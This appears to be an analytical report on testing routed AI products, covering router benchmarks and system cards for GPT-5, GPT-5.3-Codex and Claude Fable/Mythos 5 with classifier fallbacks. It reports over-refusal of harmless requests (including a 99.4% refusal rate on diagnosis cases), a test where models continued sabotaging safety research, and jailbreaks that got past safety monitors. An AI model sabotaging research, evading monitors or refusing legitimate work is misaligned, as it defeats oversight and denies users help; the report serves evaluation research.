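A certifier who tested this router only on familiar requests would rate it much higher. With random splits, it beat even the hindsight baseline at every pool size, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. If the hospital trains its router on messages about chest pain, skin and medication, tests it on more of the same, and then opens a maternity service, the test results will be of little use in predicting how the router will handle maternity messages. It may send them all to one model, and the hospital might have chosen a different one.

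Choosing a baseline on the test data can only make it look better, so the direction of the effect is certain, but its size is not. Three of the seven safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina checked met their preset criterion, and the effect was large only on the HELM requests. Copyright requests account for much of it. Without them, the extra loss from held-out categories for pools of two falls from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1. The result also depends on the judges. With one of them alone, the 11.3-point difference for the full pool shrinks to 1.2. On LLMRouterBench's own accuracy data, choosing the baseline in hindsight made no difference with all 20 small models in the pool.

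Bhatti and Vaddina also found that the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A hospital assistant that refused to sort any messages would score well on a test that measures only harm.

### Commercial routers against a weighted coin

A fixed model is a poor comparison for routers that mainly save money, because its cost can't be adjusted to match the router's. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, therefore used a random baseline. It sends each question at random to either the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5, the most accurate model they tested, with the odds set so that its average cost matches that of the router under test. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark with over 405,000 recorded outputs, had used a similar baseline, and none of its learned routers beat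 it.

Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. They recorded which model each router chose, then generated and marked the answers themselves so that prices and marking were the same for all. None of the routers beat choosing a model by coin toss. Microsoft's router was less accurate than the coin toss by 8.4 percentage points in Balanced mode and 2.2 points in Quality mode. OrcaRouter did worst, at 10.5 points below. The vLLM Semantic Router came closest, at 1 point below, which is within the margin of error, but the researchers had set it up with training questions from the same benchmarks.

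Choosing the two models by their results on the test questions would inflate this baseline's score too, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the gap either, because no router beat a coin flip between models that the router itself could use.

The routers hardly responded to difficulty. On a scale where 1 means harder questions always go to stronger models and 0 means no relationship, none scored above 0.20. Many sent nearly all questions from one source to the same model. In five settings, routers tended to pick more expensive models for questions with shorter answers, although those questions were generally easier. OpenRouter's automatic router picks the models its users have called most often for similar tasks in the past seven days, so its choices can change when other customers' habits change.

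Wang and colleagues argue that the standard way of scoring routers encourages them to ignore difficulty. Suppose that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Using a stronger model (θ₁) instead of a weaker one (θ₂) then raises the chance of a correct answer by

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

This gain is largest when d is halfway between the two abilities. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, it is 46 percentage points at d = 1 but only 4 at d = 5. A router that maximizes accuracy on a given budget will therefore send the hardest questions to the cheap model, because both models would probably get them wrong.

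That may be reasonable for trivia, but a hospital would probably want its best model to handle the hardest messages, even when that model is unlikely to succeed. Wang and colleagues suggest also measuring how many hard questions reach the stronger model, counting a question as hard if at least half of all models fail it. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about what users want.

They built a router that routes questions by difficulty, and it was no more accurate than the coin. One reason is that the two models were only 1.6 percentage points apart, which left little to gain. Another is that difficulty was hard to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.59 on familiar categories and 0.12 on held-out ones. Ten times as much training data didn't help the router rank questions within an unfamiliar source, so the limit may be how much a question's text reveals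 about its difficulty.

All these questions were single messages in English, and the test measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful.

### Harmful requests that look easy

A router that considers only cost and quality can send harmful requests to a model that won't refuse them. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tests for this with its DSC (Diverse, Simple, and Categorized) benchmark, which combines easy questions in coding, mathematics and translation with tests of privacy and safety.

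Three of the routers tested were trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, some made by people and some by an AI judge. Given 50 harmful requests, these routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% to the stronger model. They also sent it nearly all the simple arithmetic, which the weaker model could do. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent 10% and 69% of the harmful requests to their stronger model.

The first router chose between a stronger model, GPT-4o, which refused all the requests in their plain form, and a weaker one, Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them. The product would have complied with 96% of the requests, according to the weighted sum for a routed product's failure rate.

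These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But any router that learns only which answers people prefer can have the same fault. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled the router's training data, so unfamiliar queries don't explain the fault. A test that included harmful requests exposed it, but holding out categories might not have. Someone can also word a query to make the router choose a different model, and a test on ordinary queries may not show how the router responds to that.

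### Routers in long conversations

A router that reads only the latest message in a conversation can misjudge it, as the hospital's router did with the reply "a bit, on the stairs". Reading the whole conversation doesn't always help. For example, Xue and colleagues note that a long answer containing code can dominate the router's assessment of an unrelated question that follows.

One paper compared its own router, which keeps a running summary of the conversation, with a router that reads single messages. An AI judge scored the answers. In conversations of two turns, the single-message router did slightly better, with a best average quality of 0.96 against 0.94. In conversations of eight or more turns, it fell to 0.90 while the summary router rose to 0.97. A certifier who tested only short conversations would have preferred the router that did worse in long ones, though the longest group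 had only about 380 conversations.

A router's earlier choices can also affect its later ones through price. AI companies charge less for text that a model has already processed, so a router that accounts for this will favour a model that answered earlier turns. Two patients could send the same message after the same conversation and get different models, because different models had answered their earlier messages.

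Xue and colleagues test routers in two ways. In replay, nine models have already answered every turn of 3,996 recorded conversations, and the tester looks up the score of the model the router picks. Replay takes little compute and is repeatable, but as with any recorded conversation, the router's choice never changes what the user writes next. In interactive sessions, a simulated user replies to the chosen model's answer.

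### What a router test must contain

A usable test for the hospital would begin by having every model answer the same messages several times, because a model's answers vary. Clinicians would label the answers, counting urgent messages marked as routine separately from false alarms. Some messages should be of kinds the developer never used to train or tune the router, such as anything about maternity, and some should be requests the assistant ought to refuse. The hospital needs separate results for familiar and unfamiliar messages on each route, and results from whole conversations. The report should also state the versions of the router and the pool, and the date if the router's choices depend on recent traffic.

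The tester should choose any fixed model or random mix for comparison before seeing the test labels, as Bhatti and Vaddina recommend. They also recommend naming the held-out groups and publishing the results for each request, so that others can rescore the router against a different baseline. These comparisons show whether routing is worth having, but not whether the product is safe enough, because a router can beat every baseline and still fail too often.

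If the supplier can't show how the router handles unfamiliar messages, the certifier can instead use the ceiling for the worst possible router, measured on a sample of those messages. The supplier could lower that ceiling by offering fewer models, probably with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that, even with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty, the best pool of two models was at most one percentage point less accurate than the best pool of any size.

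## What AI developers test before releasing a routed product

When developers release a model or product, they report their tests of it in a system card. For products that switch between models, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published results for one model at a time. Their cards also include some evidence on how well the switching works, and since June 2026 Anthropic has run some tests on whole products with switching turned on. In the most informative of these tests, the product behaved slightly worse than its main model did without a fallback.

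### Separate results for GPT-5's models

GPT-5 was the first widely used routed product. OpenAI described it in August 2025 as a fast model that answers most questions (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model for harder problems (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chooses between them. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools and what the user asked for, so writing "think hard about this" could send the query to the reasoning model. Once users reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model answered their queries instead.

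OpenAI tested these models separately. In one test, it inserted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) into harmful requests and had AI graders check the answers. Subtracting the published scores from 1 gives the share of unsafe answers:

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
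| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

The fast model did worse in every row, by a factor of about 7 for sexual content and about 50 for violence. Each model's rate covers all the test prompts, so neither is the product's rate. If the two models never failed on the same prompt, the product's rate for non-violent crime could be anywhere from zero to 7.1%, depending on the router. The reasoning model's 0.5% probably underestimates the product's rate, because the fast model answered most questions and an attacker can word a jailbreak to look simple.

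Subscribers who hit the limit could get fewer wrong answers from a fallback model, but also far fewer right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of questions and gpt-5-thinking on 40%. The mini model declined to answer about half the questions and was right on only 22%, compared with 55% for the larger model.

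OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a ChatGPT setting that gives the reasoning model extra parallel computing power. It judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies". That is plausible for refusals, since the underlying model is the same, but less convincing for results that depend on ability, because the extra computation is meant to improve answers, including answers to dangerous questions that the model fails to refuse. Running a few hundred of the same prompts in both settings would have been a useful check.

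The result closest to a conditional failure rate came from early trials on real ChatGPT traffic. Sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) was 69% rarer in gpt-5-main's answers than in those of its predecessor, GPT-4o, for free users and 75% rarer for paying users. OpenAI doesn't state whether the router chose which messages gpt-5-main received in those trials. If it did, these figures, unlike those from the other tests, measure the model on the messages it would get in the product.

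OpenAI wrote in the card that it planned to combine these capabilities in a single model. It has since partly done so with GPT-6 Sol, but ChatGPT still switches models automatically for safety. Testing those switches means testing how well the product recognises risk.

### Switching models when a request looks risky

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, sends some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to unnamed "less capable models". When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it could not rule out that the model was able to automate serious cyberattacks, so it added a monitor that reads prompts, tool calls and outputs. In this monitor, a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether it is high-risk.

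OpenAI measured the monitor's recall, the share of high-risk content that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged content that really is high-risk. It set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On difficult examples, the second stage had these results:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The second stage missed 22% of the high-risk prompts, and 63% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, so error rates should be lower in ordinary use. It also accepted many false alarms in order to catch as many high-risk prompts as possible. But if a product reroutes flagged work, programmers doing harmless security work may get a weaker model, whose performance GPT-5.3-Codex's scores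 don't describe.

OpenAI also paid for 3,526 hours of attacks on the monitor. In 1,375 of those hours, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which had to work on all six forbidden requests in a set. They found six such jailbreaks and another 14 that worked on at least four of the requests. In the remaining hours, they found 132 confirmed cases that the monitor should have caught but didn't. The testers used earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI expects that the newer model would change the results "but likely not significantly".

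More importantly, the monitor blocked flagged content during these attacks, while the released product reroutes some of it. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also blocked flagged content. AISI needed about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed 200 tries at each. Because a flag ended the attempt in both tests, neither shows what happens when a weaker model takes over partway through an attack.

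There is less published evidence on how ChatGPT switches sensitive and emotional conversations to another model, a feature OpenAI introduced later in 2025. OpenAI was still developing its tests for emotional dependency and distress when it released GPT-5, so the GPT-5 card has no benchmark for whether the reasoning model handles such conversations better or how reliably a router could identify them.

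### One model, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with extra classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

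Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers both products. Anthropic chose which of the two to test "depending on context" and noted its choice each time. It tested for dangerous abilities on Mythos 5 or on earlier versions without safeguards, to find out the most that the model can do. That is sensible for this aim, but it misses cases where the public product behaves differently. Anthropic sometimes covered those cases by inference. For example, it summarized tests in which outsiders try to hijack the model while it works as an agent, and gave a result for Mythos 5 "(and by extension Fable 5)", although Opus 4.8 does part of Fable's work.

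What happens to a flagged request depends on where the user sent it from:

| Where the request comes from | What happens when a classifier flags it | Models that may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | The newest Opus model answers | Fable 5, Opus 4.8 |
| Developer API, default setting | Anthropic blocks it and returns a reason | Fable 5 |
| Developer API, with Anthropic's fallback turned on | A designated model answers | Fable 5 and the designated model |
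| Developer API, with the developer's own fallback | The developer's software decides | Fable 5 and any other model |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The newest Opus model answers, and nobody can turn this off | Fable 5, Opus 4.8 |

The name "Claude Fable 5" covers several routed products and one that isn't routed. If a hospital built its triage assistant on the API with the default setting, and the chemistry classifier flagged a patient's message about swallowing pesticide, the assistant would get a refusal. In Claude's own app, Opus would answer the same message, so the hospital wouldn't discover the refusal by testing Fable 5 there.

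Because Anthropic's rule is that the newest Opus model answers flagged requests, the pool can change without any change to Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, six weeks after Fable 5. By September, Anthropic was testing the next version, Fable 5.1, with two fallbacks, Opus 4.8 for flagged cyber requests and Opus 5 for flagged requests about biology or AI research. The router had changed even sooner. On June 11, two days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic revised that model's card because the safeguard on building frontier AI now triggered a fallback to Opus, which it hadn't done at first.

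When Anthropic assessed whether Fable might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in governments, it described Fable's overall behaviour as "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". It had assessed Opus 4.8 in an earlier card, so this time it assessed only Mythos 5. For single messages, the sum of the two models' rates of harm is a reasonable upper limit on Fable's rate.

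But the ceiling doesn't cover handovers, in which Opus continues a task that Fable began. In a related test reported in the card, AISI gave models the record of a task in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research, and checked whether they would continue the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so in 14% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 1%. This suggests that a handover from Fable to Opus is safer than a switch back to Fable, which the apps allow, and that the switch back should be tested separately.

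### The argument that Fable 5 adds no hacking ability

Mythos 5 is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic needed to show that the public couldn't use that ability through Fable 5. Anthropic argued that Fable's performance on cyber tasks is "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently fire on its cyber tests and Opus 4.8 then takes over. It therefore published no cyber capability scores for Fable itself.

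Anthropic reports how often Fable's safeguards flagged runs of one of these tests, ExploitBench. The model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to build an attack that exploits it. The test has 41 flaws and 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic ran each flaw five times in each of two modes, for a total of 410 runs of up to 300 turns each. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

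The classifiers missed three of 410 runs, which is good evidence that they notice undisguised attempts to build an exploit. The miss rate is below about 2% at 95% confidence, though this bound is somewhat higher after accounting for ten runs sharing each flaw.

It is weaker evidence that Fable is no better than Opus, because a flag doesn't undo the work that came before it. The flagged runs lasted 27 turns on average, or 9% of the budget, which may be enough to locate the bug and trigger a crash. Some may also have lasted much longer. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, up to 27% of the flagged runs, or 109 runs, could have lasted 100 turns or more. The real number is probably much smaller, but Anthropic would need to publish the distribution to confirm this.

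Opus then starts from whatever Fable has done. In Ganz and colleagues' programming tests, a weaker model did better when it could see the stronger model's work. If hacking works the same way, a run that starts on Fable and finishes on Opus 4.8 would average more than 5.56 milestones. On the API, a developer could also pass Fable's unfinished work to a model from another company.

The simplest check would be to run ExploitBench on Fable with the fallback to Opus turned on and publish the score. Anthropic obtained its ExploitBench scores from Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, so it seems to have applied Fable's classifiers to those runs without letting Opus finish them. Anthropic could also report how many milestones each run had passed when the classifiers flagged it.

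Another test in the card shows why it matters whether a flag blocks a request or reroutes it. Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests as an automated attacker, which tried to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could break a task into small pieces and retry after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. If Fable had handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and performed about as well itself, the attacker should have completed closer to 57%, so a flag in this test probably stopped the request. The 5% would then describe Fable on the API's default setting, not in the apps.

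Anthropic argues that because Opus 4.8 was already on sale, releasing Fable adds little risk if it gives attackers only the help that Opus would have given them. This argument doesn't depend on the lower figure. It covers only the difference in risk between the two products, so a regulator who wants to know how much harm Fable could do in total would have to add the results for Opus 4.8.

The firing count also comes from runs in which nobody tried to hide anything. Results on disguised attacks were mixed. AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. In a private contest on Fable itself, people made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded. In a public contest, two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, each on a single task.

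Participants in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8 running safeguards similar to Fable's, not Fable itself. The substitute isn't exact, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the first stage of the cyber safeguard is a probe that reads the model's internal activations, and each model needs its own probe. So when Anthropic replaces the main model, it also replaces part of the router, and tests of the old probe may not apply to the new one.

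Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, repeats the argument in nearly the same words, but changes to the safeguards mean it now covers fewer tasks. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks such searches only in compiled programs. On OSS-Fuzz, in which a model looks for a flaw in open-source software and begins to exploit it, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the earlier card. Someone who asks Fable 5.1 only to find the flaw should now get the stronger model's help. Anthropic intends this, since defenders are more likely than attackers to have the source code, but Fable 5.1 therefore performs like Opus 4.8 only on the tasks it still blocks.

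### Tests with switching turned on

Anthropic also tested Fable 5 in roughly the form the public would use. It sent harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages to Fable 5 with classifiers and switching active, and to Mythos 5 without them. Fable gave harmless responses to 96.9% of the requests and Mythos to 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Switching had no visible effect, presumably because the classifiers target a few topics and the requests covered many others. Adding the system prompt from Claude's website, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, raised Fable's figure to 98.5%, cutting failures by about half. On this test, the prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

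Anthropic calls the Fable figures a "point-in-time snapshot", because system prompts and classifiers differ between surfaces and change on a different schedule from the models. The biology figures soon went out of date because a change in August cut the number of blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

The largest behavioural test in the June card is an audit in which AI investigators look for deception, help with misuse and similar faults. Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations on Mythos 5 alone. It acknowledged that these don't capture the effect of Fable's safeguards, so it added about 440 with the safeguards and the fallback turned on. These covered only attempts at misuse and allowed the investigator 50 actions each. Fable 5 seemed harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, and more than half of the transcripts included a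 fallback to Opus.

Fallbacks are much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The audit is therefore informative about misuse, where Opus answers many of the queries, but its scores don't represent the product's average behaviour. Estimating the average would require a stratified test of flagged and unflagged conversations.

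For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran part of its standard audit on the full system, with about 720 investigations per product compared with about 4,100 for the model alone. Anthropic found that falling back to other models "causes minor regressions on several dimensions", because some conversations moved to a less aligned model. Opus 5 had shown the same effect. Anthropic adds that the fallback model is also less capable, so its help is less useful to someone with bad intentions.

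Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and with fallback, while Mythos 5.1 ran without the cyber classifiers, and its other classifiers could stop a conversation but not move it to another model. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fallback, because the two products differed in what they flagged as well as in what happened after a flag. Running Fable 5.1 twice, once with fallback and once with blocking, would isolate that effect.

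Still, the result shows that a safety fallback can make a product less safe in some respects. Anthropic's fallback reduces what a malicious user can obtain, but it also leaves some conversations to a model that is more likely to misbehave. A hospital that worries more about an assistant's carelessness than about bioweapons could be worse off with the fallback.

A similar pattern may exist for attacks. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 card's tests ran on the fallback model. If so, results for the main model alone would make the product look more secure than it is, and Anthropic could not extend them to Fable as it did in June. The safeguards also hinder ordinary work. By paddo's account, they lowered Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points in tasks unrelated to hacking.

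*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers the version released on November 9, again describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz's review of the new card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), discusses Mythos by default and Fable only where the two differ in an important way. The biology exercise he quotes from the card used Mythos 5.2, and the participating teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability, so the same model can do worse in one product than in another even when no fallback is involved.

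Anthropic can turn the safeguards off to measure the model and on to measure the product. Outside testers with ordinary access cannot do this, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for that reason.

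## What independent testers found when Claude Fable 5 switched models

Outside testers couldn't turn off Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but they could choose how to score the tasks that the safeguards flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked second under one scoring rule and 94th under another on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Three ways to score a flagged task

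When the safeguards flag a task, a tester can accept the fallback model's answer as the product's answer, which gives a blended score. The tester can also count every flagged task as a failure, or leave flagged tasks out of the score. Let b be the share of tasks that the safeguards flag, u the success rate on unflagged tasks, and v the success rate on flagged tasks when the fallback is on.

| Scoring rule | Score | Question it answers |
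|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answer | (1 − b)u + bv | How well does the product do with its fallback on, as in Claude's apps? |
| Count a block as a failure | (1 − b)u | How well does it do with no fallback, as on the API's default setting? |
| Score only untouched tasks | u | How well does Fable 5 do on the tasks its safeguards leave to it? |

The untouched score is 1 minus Fable's failure rate on the tasks that weren't flagged. It doesn't measure what the underlying model could do on all the tasks, because the flagged ones may be easier or harder.

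The testing company Vals AI published enough about the next version, Fable 5.1, for a reader to calculate how often fallback models helped, how often those tasks succeeded, and how often Fable 5.1 succeeded without help. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1. The blended score was 85.02%, or 79.03% with those 23 tasks counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 succeeded. Fable 5.1 therefore completed 211 of the other 244 tasks, or 86.5%. Without the count of 23, a reader could calculate only bv, the share of tasks done without fallback multiplied by the score on those tasks, and not the score itself.

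### The launch scores

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The firm published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time. It recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests in the index, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback on 9% of the questions. If those questions had counted as failures, the score would have been between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 had answered correctly. If Opus 4.8 got them right at the same rate as on the whole exam, a little under 46%, Fable 5's score would have been about 49% and its lead about 3 points.

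The fallback rate depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of real-world office work, while Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over its own users. A hospital couldn't rely on any of these rates and would have to measure the rate on its own patients' messages.

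Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because it found so many refusals on the API (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It then published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. Fable 5's overall index score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

The two GPQA scores differ by bv, the share of all questions that Opus answered correctly after a flag, which is 37.6%. Another 6.8% of questions were answered wrongly, and any number of those may also have been flagged. Between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions were therefore flagged and went to Opus, though the blended score is listed under Fable's name.

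The overall index lost only 0.22 points, probably because it leaves out GPQA Diamond and consists mostly of work that the classifiers rarely flag. Counting blocks as failures can't raise the score on any benchmark, so no other gain could have offset the fall on GPQA. If GPQA had a weight of g in the index, its fall alone would have lowered the index by 37.62 × g points, so g is at most about 0.6%. A buyer who looked only at the index would conclude that the safeguards hardly affect the product, which is true for that mix of tasks but badly wrong for science questions. Including GPQA would have helped only partly, because in an average of ten equally weighted tests, a fall of 37.6 points on one test lowers the average by only 3.8 points.

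### When the scoring rule changes the ranking

Whether Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 can depend on the scoring rule. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) scored Fable 5 in two ways on three text benchmarks. Opus 4.8 refused almost nothing, so one score is enough for it.

| | Fable 5, refusals as failures | Fable 5, answered questions only | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
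| First benchmark | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Second benchmark | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Third benchmark | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |

Fable loses to Opus on two of the three benchmarks if refusals count as failures, but wins on all three if they are excluded. Both comparisons are useful, but in the second, Opus's score covers every question, while Fable's covers only the 80% to 87% it answered. If the refused questions were harder than average, excluding them would inflate Fable's score, and its lead on the first benchmark is only 1.6 points. It would be fairer to score Opus on only the questions Fable answered.

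A fourth test shows how misleading the untouched score can be. It asks the model to name likely diagnoses for 1,122 cases, and Fable refused 1,115 of them. The study could score only six of its responses. By the published percentages, four of the six (67%) put the right diagnosis first, compared with 27.4% for Opus 4.8 on all 1,122 cases. Six answers are too few to show which model diagnoses better. The 99.4% refusal rate would matter far more to a clinic using the API without a fallback.

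For single-question tests, a tester can predict the blended score without running the product. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) gave the same prompts to Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone, and Fable with the fallback on. Opus alone scored 0.74. Fable's own answers, combined with Opus's answers to the prompts Fable refused, predicted a score of 0.91. The product scored 0.92, a difference of one task in 120. This is good evidence that the fallback did what Anthropic's documentation describes, at least on these prompts. The method works because Opus starts each question afresh, which it doesn't do when the switch comes partway through a task.

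### The scores from Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks that experts had already completed for their jobs. The agents redid the work on a virtual computer, and 152 of the tasks are available for public testing. The safeguards sometimes switched a task from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the agent software recorded the switch in an event log instead of in the answer.

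According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. The combined rate was 22.0%, and the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks. These figures don't fit together. At a share of 35%, the combined rate would be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

To reach 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be about 15%, or 23 tasks instead of 53.

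The main results from Sun and colleagues confirm the 22.0%. They break it down by difficulty, with Fable passing 34.3% of the easiest tasks, 20.9% of the middle group and none of the hardest, but not by which model answered. One possible explanation for the one-point mismatch between the split by model and the combined rate is that the 35% counts every task in which a classifier fired at least once, while the 17.6% covers a smaller group in which Opus did a substantial part of the work. Another is that the split and the combined rate come from different sets of runs, since the researchers have revised the paper several times. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. The mismatch is fewer than two tasks out of 152, so a small correction to any of the numbers could also remove it.

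The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% is weak evidence of the effect of switching. If the groups contained 99 and 53 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 5.2-point difference. The groups also contain different tasks. Opus 4.8 working alone in the same agent software passed 15.8% of the whole test, slightly less than the 17.6% for diverted tasks. Fable's earlier work may have helped on the diverted tasks, or those tasks may have been easier. Running Opus alone on them would show which explanation is right.

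### Why ARC Prize did not run its verified tests

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, published no verified score for Fable 5 at launch because it objected to data retention, not to the switching. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The foundation tests commercial models on questions it keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. Those questions have to pass through the developer's servers, so ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to retain no data. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

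Some other testers withheld their private questions for the same reason. The retention rule therefore removed some of the evidence hardest for a developer to game, and no scoring rule can make up for that. Anthropic dropped the retention rule for Opus 5 in July, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar games.

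### How the safeguards changed after launch

When Fable 5 came out on June 9, its safeguard against helping people build frontier AI was hidden from users. Flagged requests stayed on Fable, but Anthropic made the model less effective at them. The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or fine-tuning a small part of it. All three scoring rules fail here because a tester can't tell which tasks the safeguard affected.

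After widespread criticism, Anthropic changed this on June 11 so that the requests visibly go to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for the original design. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and ready sooner. It called the original design "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

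The hidden safeguard affected few published scores. It applied to about 0.03% of queries, or about three in a test of 10,000 ordinary queries. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses this percentage. But a benchmark on training infrastructure could consist largely of queries that triggered the safeguard, and any score on such a benchmark from those first two days comes from a version of Fable that no longer exists.

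Anthropic later withdrew its newest models temporarily, then released Fable 5 again with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which makes the APEX benchmarks, ran the same tests before and after. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in tasks that require diagnosing faults from a running system's logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on tasks that require connecting systems fell by only two points. On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, Fable solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

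Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier, which flags more harmless debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. This explanation fits the pattern, but the size of the fall is surprising. Opus alone scored 45.3%, about 20 points below Fable's June score. If it scored the same on the tasks it took over, more than half of the benchmark would have had to move to Opus to produce a ten-point fall. The classifier may have flagged that many tasks, or it may have flagged the ones where Fable's advantage was greatest. Opus may also have done worse when it took over partway through a task than when it worked alone. Knowing how many tasks in each run had a fallback would help distinguish these explanations.

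Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the previous day's update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly stay on Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to an Opus model.

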